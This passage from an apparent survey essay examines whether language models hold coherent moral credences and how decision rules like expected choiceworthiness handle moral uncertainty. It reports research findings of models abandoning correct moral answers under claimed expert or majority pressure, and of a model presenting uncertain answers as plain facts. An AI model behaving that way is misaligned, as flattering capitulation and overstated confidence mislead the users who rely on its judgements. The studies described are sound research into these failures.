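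An AI can also have a sensible credence and express it badly. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, but states all 50 as plain facts. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users are misled because it doesn't express its doubt. An AI that is 60% confident that eating meat is wrong should therefore make its doubt clear.

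Checking an AI's verdicts is not enough to test whether it responds to reasons. Russo and colleagues found that ten values made up 82% of those that models mentioned when explaining their judgements, while people's ten most common values made up 35% of theirs, so a model can agree with people while considering a narrower range of reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether models can identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, combine them into a judgement, and recognise when they need more information. In the case of the friend who lied about the pet's illness, a good answer might ask whether the owner is likely to learn the truth from the vet.

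These tests still involve moral assumptions, though usually less controversial ones than a full answer key. Almost everyone agrees that whether a lie will hurt someone matters and the colour of the liar's shirt doesn't. It is harder to say whether an AI should be more willing to break a rule to save its user's family than to save strangers. People in Sauter and Schirmer's survey were more willing to break a rule for family, but a strict utilitarian would call that a bias.

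## Do language models have coherent moral credences?

Researchers don't need an answer key to test whether a model's moral credences are coherent, because they only have to compare the credences with each other. But first they have to find the credences. A language model answers a question by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program then picks one token, and the process repeats. If someone asks a model whether eating meat is wrong, there are at least four things we could treat as its credence:

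1. The probability it gives to "yes" as the first token of its answer.
2. The number it writes when someone asks how confident it is.
3. How often it answers "yes" when someone asks the question many times.
4. The credence that best explains its choices when something is at stake.

How often an AI gives an answer can differ from its credence in that answer, even when the credence is definite. Suppose an AI is 70% confident that eating meat is wrong and is asked for a yes or no answer. To have the best chance of being right, it should answer "yes" every time, so the frequency of its answers would suggest a credence of 100%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that the frequency matches the credence only if the model picks answers in proportion to its confidence. Researchers who sample answers usually assume that it does.

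The frequency also depends on temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, it answers "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so "yes" comes up 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%, of the time, even though the model is no more confident about meat.

The other measures have problems too. A model produces its first token before it has written out any reasoning, and the token's probability may partly reflect how answers usually begin. When asked for a number, the model may write "70%" because people often say it, regardless of its internal state. We can infer a credence from choices only if we know the model's goals.

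An early attempt to deal with some of these problems came in 2023 from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clearly better action, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked about each scenario in six ways, using three question templates and both orders of the two actions. For each form z, they estimated the probability of an action from how often the model chose it, and then took the average:

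p(action) = (1/6) × Σ p(action | z).

A model that chooses the white lie half the time on every form of the question averages 0.5, but so does one that always chooses it on three forms and never on the other three. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also measured how similar a model's answers were across the forms. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were divided in ambiguous ones, but some seemed unsure about clear cases only because their answers changed with the wording.

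A model whose answers don't change with the wording of the question could still choose each action half the time, either because it is unsure which action is right or because it is certain that both are permissible. The method measures how likely a model is to choose an action, which is not quite the same as its confidence that the action is right.

### Approving and opposing

The most basic test of coherence compares a claim with its negation. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a similar test on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 settings that allowed different amounts of reasoning. In the dilemmas, a sacrifice for the greater good conflicted with a moral rule. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate question, whether they opposed it. If opposing is the opposite of approving, the frequencies of "yes" to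 the two questions should add up to 1.

Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant which answer and which came first. Converted into totals, some of the results were:

| Model | Total with "yes" and "no" ("yes" printed first) | Total with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 0.09 | 1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
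| GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning | 0.92 | 1.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything, and it seems to have favored both the word "no" and whichever answer came last. A model that neither approves of something nor opposes it could coherently answer "no" to both, but it should also reject both when the answers are A and B, and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. Luna looked nearly coherent when the answers were "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. It did the same with other labels and with more reasoning.

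Biases like these are easy to miss in clear cases. Huang models the probability that a model endorses the sacrifice, under two opposite wordings, as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the model's underlying leaning between −1 and 1, m is how far the wording pushes it, and s is how gradually its answers change. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. With a strong leaning of 0.8, the model endorses the sacrifice more than 99% of the time under either wording. With a weak leaning of 0.1, it does so 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other.

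Models answered much more consistently when Huang asked them to rate how acceptable each action was. Their leanings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across 24 versions of the rating question, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the largest bias in the yes-or-no answers was 0.91. The ratings also mostly agreed with the decisions models made when they could answer in their own words. So these models seem to have fairly stable moral leanings, and yes-or-no questions are a poor way to measure them.

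But even a stable rating of acceptability isn't a credence, because it doesn't separate how confident the model is that an act is wrong from how wrong it thinks the act is. A model that rates a lie at 3 out of 10 for acceptability might be fairly confident that the lie is wrong, or certain that it is slightly wrong.

More reasoning changed the biases but didn't reliably remove them. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned as much as possible, but each of the 23 settings had at least one measurable bias.

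### Ranking wrongs

A model can also contradict itself when it compares several acts. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models' comparisons fit any ranking. They used seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked each model which was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They did this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of comparisons per model. They read the probability of each choice from the model's first token.

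Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking weakly, meaning the model chose the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 fitted one decisively, with the model choosing the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the model might be drawing at random from several rankings, and 13 sets were consistent with this.

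An AI's credences can be coherent even if its answers about which acts are worse don't fit a single ranking. Suppose an AI is unsure how bad three acts are, and gives a credence of 1/3 to each of three rankings, from worst to least bad: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Its credence is then 2/3 that A is worse than B, 2/3 that B is worse than C, and 2/3 that C is worse than A. If it always picked the more probable answer, its answers would form a cycle. But its credences obey the probability axioms, which allow a credence of 2/3 in each of three claims that can't all be true.

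The opposite can also happen:

| A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Fits one ranking, at least weakly? | Coherent as credences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the AI is certain that A is worse than B and that B is worse than C, so it should also be certain that A is worse than C.

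Only the test for a mixture of rankings bears on coherence. Suppose the first-token probabilities are credences, and the model is certain that the seven wrongs can be ranked without ties. Its credences are then coherent exactly when some set of weights on the possible rankings produces them. Under these assumptions, 47 of the 60 sets were incoherent. The second assumption might not hold, however, because a model could reasonably treat two wrongs as equally bad or as impossible to compare.

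It is also doubtful that these probabilities were credences, because a credence about which of two acts is worse shouldn't depend on which act is presented first. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders of presentation for each model at each level of severity. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

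Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.9 that stealing is worse than lying when stealing comes first, and 0.3 when it comes second. The average of 0.6 suggests a mild leaning towards stealing being worse, which the model didn't show in either order.

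Averaging can still be useful. Huang also averaged over wordings to cancel their effects, and the results agreed with the ratings and with the models' own words. That is a reason to think the results measured something real. But a user who asks once gets an answer based on 0.9 or 0.3, and can't tell from the average which one it was.

The five models answered without reasoning, because Wasson and colleagues could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned. Newer models have since replaced them, and the study does not show whether reasoning would produce a stable ranking.

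### Telling the same story differently

Moral questions are rarely neat comparisons. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum for judging personal disputes, keeping the central conflict of each. Small edits, such as altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since giving the models the same post again changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases.

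Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. Some of these changes may have been reasonable. A person describing their own quarrel may leave out what makes them look bad, so a model could sensibly trust an outsider's account more. The effect of the prompt's format is harder to defend. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, pairs of formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

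Those four models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten cases, but ten cases are too few to generalize from. Switching on reasoning changed 1% to 9% of each model's verdicts over 100 scenarios. It more often changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

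This matters for the idea that an AI's credence in a moral claim is the sum of its credences in the theories that support the claim. If a model can change its label from "utilitarian" to "deontological" and keep its verdict, the reason may be that both theories support the verdict. But the model may also add the label after reaching the verdict, in which case the label is weak evidence of its credence in either theory.

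Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report the highest rate of contradiction, up to 78% of pairs of answers, in *Incoherent by Design?*, but their evidence is the weakest. They gave three small models four scenarios, asked three questions about each scenario for each of three ethical theories, and translated the answers into formal logic. The 78% is the average for one scenario under one theory, and is based on three pairs of answers from each model. The average over all the scenarios was 25% for duty-based questions and 22% for utilitarian ones.

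Some of the questions also emphasised different moral considerations. In the scenario with the 78% rate, someone tells their mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. One question presents this lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, while another presents telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her. A model's responses might have differed because one question raised a consideration that the model had otherwise overlooked. And most readers would not see a contradiction in the example that Nokhiz and colleagues work through, where the lie's morality depends on motives and consequences according to one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm according to the other.

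Stability isn't always a good sign either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations by their stage of moral reasoning and found that the stage hardly changed across six very different dilemmas. A model can be consistent because it has weighed each case, or because it always gives the same kind of justification. Consistency can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that making models stick to one ethical framework lowered their accuracy on labelled moral questions by 7 percentage points.

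### Changing its mind under pressure

If a user says that experts disagree with a model's moral verdict, the model needs a way to weigh that claim. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, collected 972,000 responses from nine models. They asked factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of them. The claim was "helpful" if it supported the benchmark's answer and "misleading" if it supported the other.

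| | Wrong answers corrected after helpful pressure | Right answers abandoned after misleading pressure | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

(The last column averages the nine models' separate ratios. GPT-4o's factual ratio of 3.26 raises it considerably, and three models had factual ratios below 1.)

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. A simpler explanation is that the models gave the benchmark's moral answer only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about what chance would produce. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, luck determines which pressure counts as helpful. The model would then change its mind equally often in both directions, even if it weighed each claim sensibly.

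The factual results support this explanation. The two models with the lowest factual accuracy, 53.0% and 57.8%, had factual ratios of 1.05 and 0.97. Kim and Flanigan repeated their analysis on questions that most models answered the same way, and on answers that models gave confidently. They still found that misleading pressure worked better on moral questions, but neither check removes the problem, because models can be confident and agree with each other yet match the benchmark no more often than chance. Oddly, GPT-4o, the most accurate model on factual questions, scored 48.6% on the moral ones. The labels or the conversion into two-option questions may be faulty.

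The models also changed more than a third of their moral answers without being given any new argument. This can be rational, since expert testimony can be evidence about morality. But when Kim and Flanigan told the models to judge independently of what others think, they changed only 16% to 17% of their answers, in both directions. Asking for brief reasoning raised both rates to about 51%. The weight the models gave the same testimony therefore depended heavily on the prompt.

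All nine models are old, and newer ones may resist pressure better. A fairer test would compare how models respond to good and bad moral arguments, using cases where people on both sides of the question agree about which arguments are good. This would show whether a model responds to reasons, even if nobody knows the right verdict.

### Confidence about other subjects

Some of these problems aren't specific to ethics. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models for the probabilities of historical and scientific claims and of their negations. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but for GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, the total was off by more than 10 percentage points in 59% of cases.

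A model can be well calibrated and still have incoherent credences. If it gets 40% of questions right and always reports 40% confidence, it is calibrated, but if it gives 40% to each of three incompatible answers to one question, its credences add up to 120%. Matta and colleagues found much larger errors in a model from the Qwen family. They sampled 16 answers to each question and asked the model how confident it was in each. On average, the model's total confidence across the different answers to a question differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points.

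How often the model gave an answer was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than its stated confidence or token probabilities, but these frequencies were still incoherent. Matta and colleagues compared questions that require two facts ("Who is the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?") with questions that supply the first fact ("Who is the mayor of Paris?"). Anyone who has the right answer to the first question also has the right answer to the second, so they shouldn't be more confident about the first. The model was more confident about the two-fact question in 31% of cases. Either its credences were incoherent or the frequencies didn't measure them, so the frequencies can't be used as coherent probabilities.

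The best recent models do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.6 that animal suffering matters morally. It has a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is wrong if animal suffering matters, and 0.2 that it is wrong if animal suffering doesn't. Its overall credence that eating meat is wrong should then be

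0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Potash used non-moral questions, such as whether a report is true given its source's past record, and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probabilities implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models were less coherent, and longer reasoning didn't explain the difference. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

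He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting disagreement. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's tended to stay the same, so asking again wouldn't help. This distinction would also be useful for moral credences, because averaging can hide errors that persist across wordings.

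We can't assume that GPT-6.1 Sol would be as coherent about eating meat. All the models in Potash's test did very well when the prompt supplied every number and they only had to calculate the answer. Several did much worse when they had to turn words such as "usually" into probabilities and combine multiple claims. Moral questions are more like the second task, because nobody supplies the probability that animal suffering matters.

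Potash found that a model's less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate. Part of this link holds for any subject, because if an AI's direct answer conflicts with the total implied by its other answers, at least one of the two must be wrong. Researchers could therefore use incoherence to find moral credences that need rechecking, although they couldn't tell which one to change.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

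A model's stated probabilities could be coherent and still have no influence on what it does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their stated confidence when answering factual questions. A model gained 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and got nothing if it declined to answer. To maximise its expected score, it should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is about 0.91 when the penalty is 10 points. At that penalty, a model with a confidence of 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 if it answered.

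The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was 100 points. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 when penalties were high, yet it kept answering. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Scores improved when Wang and colleagues, rather than the models, applied the formula to the stated confidences, so the confidences did contain useful information.

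If a credence is whatever best explains a pattern of choices, these choices suggest that the models were far more confident than they said. But it is at least as likely that training simply taught them to always answer. In that case, their choices would be as poor a guide to their credences as Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no" is to its own.

Training can bring a model's choices and stated confidence closer together. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six small models, and they note that earlier tests had found the leading models fairly coherent, though imperfect. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then told it how bad each kind of mistake would be and asked it to act. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions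 contradicted the probability they had just given. The probabilities also changed once the models were told how bad the mistakes would be, although the evidence was the same.

That second fault would be harder to detect in ethics. The cost of supporting a student has no bearing on whether the student will drop out, but the harm caused by telling the truth may well affect whether a lie is wrong. A moral version of the test would need morally irrelevant stakes, such as points for a correct answer.

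Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. When the trained models wrote out their reasoning, the three most coherent made the wrong choice, given their own probabilities, less than 2% of the time on familiar kinds of problem. They made more mistakes when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. The training did not correct the original probabilities, so if it worked equally well for moral claims, an AI with a credence of 0.99 that torture for fun is permissible would become more likely to act on that credence.

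## How would moral credences settle a choice?

An AI that has a credence of 0.1 that eating meat is wrong still has to decide whether to put steak on a dinner menu. For that it also needs to know how much is at stake. Philosophers call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. If CW_i(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on theory T_i, and c(T_i) is the credence in that theory, then the expected choiceworthiness of A is

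EC(A) = Σ c(T_i) × CW_i(A).

The best-known rule is to choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default because it handles moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory handles uncertainty about facts.

Vallinder applies the formula to dinner, using one theory on which animal welfare doesn't matter and one on which it does:

| | Animal welfare doesn't matter (credence 0.9) | Animal welfare matters (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
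|---|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | 15 | −100 | 3.5 |
| Don't eat meat | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an AI is 90% confident that animals don't matter morally, and that eating meat is worth 15 if they don't and −100 if they do. The expected value of eating meat is then 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5. If a meatless meal has a higher expected value, the AI should leave meat off the menu, even though it thinks animals probably don't matter. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this to wearing a seatbelt when you will probably not crash.

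### How accurate do the numbers have to be?

Only the differences between the options affect the choice. Serving meat gains 5 points if animals don't matter and loses 110 if they do. If p is the credence that they matter, the AI should serve meat only if

5 × (1 − p) > 110 × p,

which means that p is below 5/115, or about 0.043. Above that level the exact credence makes no difference. A model whose credence swings between 0.3 and 0.9 with the wording of the question would still plan the same dinner every time.

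A credence of 0.1 leaves less room for error. If that is the right credence but an overconfident AI has a credence of 0.03, it will serve the steak. Calibration errors as large as those Thomas and colleagues found on disputed cases could move the AI's credence across the threshold.

The values matter as much as the credences. Suppose we multiply both values on the theory that animals matter by some number k. Every comparison within that theory stays the same, but the threshold becomes 5 / (5 + 110k):

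| Scale k | Credence above which the AI avoids meat |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.043 |
| 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 |

At a credence of 0.1, the AI switches to meat once k falls below about 0.41. It would do so without learning anything about animals or changing its confidence that they matter.

MacAskill and colleagues estimate such a threshold for a real decision. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who fail to give to the global poor act as badly as someone who walks past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues use an estimate that about $3,200 saves a child's life. They think it would be wrong not to spend that much to rescue a drowning child, even if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of success. They infer that the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times the stakes if he is wrong, so anyone with a credence of about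 0.1 in his view should give. Their intuition is much weaker for a one-in-a-hundred chance, so someone with a credence below 0.01 can perhaps keep the money. They call the argument very rough, and it gives no clear answer for credences between 0.01 and 0.1.

### Putting theories on one scale

Vallinder says he simply assumed he could compare the two theories in the dinner example. A theory's values can be put on different scales, just as temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of a theory's values doesn't affect the choice, because every option's total changes equally. Multiplying them can change the choice, and Makins points out that nothing within the theories determines which multiple to use. Some moral views don't have a scale at all. Kant's view only ranks wrongs, and the Ten Commandments don't rank them.

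One natural idea is to use something that two theories agree about as a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues test this on utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. On both views, saving two people in the same situation is twice as good as saving one, so perhaps the unit is saving one person.

Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years of life. A utilitarian values a life by its length, and a prioritarian values it by the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, the drug is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If we treat these values as equal, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If she is 64, the drug is still worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. The exchange rate therefore depends on whom we imagine saving, since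 one prioritarian unit now equals about 17 utilitarian units.

Sepielli once suggested that a whole ranking of acts shared by two moral theories could serve as a common scale for both. For example, someone may be unsure about buying factory-farmed meat but sure how three other acts compare. They believe that slightly raising the wages of unskilled workers is a little better than buying an alternative to the meat, which is far better than paying for cruelty to human beings. Both theories share this ranking, but buying the meat is morally equivalent to raising the wages on one theory and to paying for the cruelty on the other.

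Toby Ord and Brian Hedden showed him that it can't. Two theories can agree about the order of some acts, and about the ratios between the gaps, without agreeing about the size of any gap. Assuming that they do can lead to a contradiction, as these invented numbers for five acts show:

| | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap C–D | Gap D–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory X | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Theory Y | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

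Both theories make the gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C, so we might compare the theories by treating that gap as the same size on both. One unit on X would then equal five units on Y. But both also make the gap between C and D equal to the gap between D and E, and if we treat that gap as the same size instead, five units on X equal one unit on Y.

Sepielli now thinks that the comparison can be part of what a person is unsure about. He imagines a student who learns how factory farms work and begins to suspect that they are as bad as cruelty to humans. She thinks buying the meat might be very bad, not that cruelty to humans might be fairly harmless. So she is unsure between two theories that treat cruelty to humans as equally bad, and this fixes the exchange rate between them.

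This seems right about the student, who changed one opinion and kept the rest. It helps less with an AI that is unsure between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, since neither view is a small revision of the other. Such an AI could divide its credence among versions of a theory with different scales. In the dinner example, it might give 0.05 to a version with k = 1 and 0.05 to a version with k = 0.1. The average k is 0.55, which is above 0.41, so it would still avoid meat. But the versions with the largest scales have the most influence on this average. A credence of 0.001 in a version with k = 1,000 would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

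Ted Lockhart proposed imposing a common scale instead of looking for one. In each decision, his rule treats the best options on every theory as equally good and the worst options as equally bad, except for theories on which all the options are equal. Suppose an AI has equal credence in two theories:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2 rescaled | Average before rescaling | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
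| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

At face value, C narrowly wins. After rescaling, B wins easily, which seems sensible because it is nearly the best option on both theories. Rescaling works less well in the dinner case. With only two options, it makes the gap between them the same size on both theories, so a grave wrong counts for no more than a slightly less enjoyable meal. The 0.9 credence then outweighs the 0.1, and the AI serves meat.

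Sepielli objects that Lockhart's choice of scale is arbitrary, since we could just as well match each theory's best option and its average. Lockhart defends his rule as fair, but Sepielli replies that people can't treat a theory unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli where the theories are comparable. But they think an AI needs some way to avoid favouring one theory if there is no fact about how the theories compare.

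Their example is the choice between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism. If we match the two theories in a world with only one person, total utilitarianism settles almost every real question about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. Average utilitarianism settles almost every question if we instead match them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give all theories the same variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. But within a single decision between two options, this has the same effect as Lockhart's rule.

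Makins takes the scale for comparing moral theories from the person who has to choose. He asks how much that person would desire each option if a given theory were true. One person's desires can be compared even when the theories can't. But someone who would care little about animals even if they mattered morally would then give animal suffering little weight. For an AI, the scale would depend on preferences that its developers had trained into it.

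### When a tiny credence decides

Expected choiceworthiness gives extra weight to theories with high stakes, so a theory the agent considers very unlikely can determine the choice. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is therefore minus infinity, and it would be the same if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion.

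Doug could avoid this result by giving absolutism no credence, but MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, since serious philosophers have held such views. He can't simply accept the result either, because he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and perhaps in others on which each option is infinitely right. The formula then can't rank his options. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite values cause the same trouble in decisions under factual uncertainty, such as whether to attend church for a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. This reply defends the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty, but it doesn't settle Doug's choice.

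They also suggest that Doug could match the theories on how bad it is to lie, instead of on how good it is to save a life. Saving a life is then infinitely important on utilitarianism and almost worthless on absolutism. If he has even a small credence in this way of matching them, he should lie. But this makes the decision depend on his credences in different exchange rates, and those credences seem even harder to justify than his credences in the theories.

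Fanaticism doesn't require infinite stakes. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a small firefighting robot called FROBO that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. The room on the left is home to four people, but there is only a 50% chance that they are inside. FROBO has a duty-based theory on which rescuing someone in plain danger comes first:

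| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Duty-based theory (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

FROBO goes right, even though it has nearly all its credence in utilitarianism, which favors going left. The rooms differ by 1 on utilitarianism and by 9,000 on the duty-based theory, so FROBO would go left only if its credence in the duty-based theory were below 1 in 9,001. Fanaticism thus makes choices depend on the credences that are hardest to check. Even if we knew which moral claims were true, we would need thousands of independent claims to tell whether an AI's credences of 0.0001 should have been 0.001.

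Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be, and propose two alternatives. One is to choose the option with the highest median value, weighting each theory by its credence. FROBO's medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so FROBO goes left. This rule isn't fanatical at all, but with two theories it always follows the one with a credence above 0.5, so a credence of 0.49 that an act is monstrous would have no effect.

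The other alternative is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. In the dinner example, leaving out 5% of the credence at each end gives meat an average of about 8.6, still less than 10. Leaving out 10% at each end removes the −100, so meat averages 15 and the AI serves it. Someone therefore has to decide how much credence in a serious wrong the AI should ignore.

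### Rules that need less information

The simplest alternative is to act on the most probable theory. An AI that follows this rule doesn't need a common scale, and its credences only need to rank the right theory first. But it is hard to decide what counts as one theory. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under this rule, she should kill the one person. But if she notices two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 0.3, the view that forbids killing becomes the most probable, and she should refuse.

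Two defenders of the rule, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, count theories as the same only if a person is certain that they will never differ on what she should do. By that test, people usually have very little credence in any one theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. The rule would require her to follow utilitarianism even when doing so is wrong according to all 98 others.

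She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. This avoids the problem of counting theories but ignores how wrong each option might be. Suppose a doctor is 50% confident that a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One option is permissible if it doesn't matter but extremely wrong if it does, and the reverse is true of another. A compromise would be slightly wrong either way, so the rule excludes it, even though it is the only option that avoids the risk of doing something extremely wrong.

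Voting keeps more of the information. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for each alternative ranked below it. The AI weights the points by its credence in each theory. But when theories provide more than a ranking, the Borda rule ignores the extra information. In the example used to illustrate Lockhart's rule, A, B and C tie under the Borda rule, although B is nearly the best option on both theories.

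An AI with imprecise credences could reject an option only when some alternative does better across its whole range of credences. Suppose its credence that animals matter ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. Avoiding meat has the higher expected choiceworthiness throughout that range, so the AI can reject meat without settling on a single credence. If the range is 0.02 to 0.2, meat does better at the low end and worse at the high end, so both menus are acceptable. The AI could handle uncertainty about the exchange rate k in the same way, using a range of values.

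| Rule | What the credences must get right | Dinner menu |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected choiceworthiness | The sizes of the credences, at least near the threshold, and even tiny credences if the stakes are huge | No meat |
| Most probable theory | Which theory comes first, given a way of counting theories | Meat |
| Option most likely to be permissible | Which option is permissible on the largest share of the credence | Meat |
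| Borda rule | Each theory's share of the credence | Meat |
| Acceptable across a range | A range that includes every reasonable credence | No meat from 0.05 to 0.5; either menu from 0.02 to 0.2 |

Requiring agreement across a range can also give an unlikely theory too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues consider a similar rule for theories that leave some options incomparable. The rule fills in the missing comparisons in every consistent way, and ranks one option above another only if it ranks higher every time. Suppose someone is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and 0.01% confident in a theory on which nobody can compare benefits to different people. She can either save a hundred lives or prevent another person's headache. One way of filling in the second theory makes the headache a trillion times as important as the lives, so she can't rank the two options. MacAskill and colleagues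 avoid this by rescaling the filled-in versions to have the same variance as utilitarianism, but then she again needs an imposed scale.

### Machines with several moral theories

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that intelligent machines should take moral uncertainty into account. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes his paper as the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, and adds the concrete algorithms and experiments that it lacked. Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Instead of a single reward, their agent had a separate measure of choiceworthiness for each moral theory. The designer set the agent's credences in the theories, perhaps after surveying the people affected, and the agent didn't revise them.

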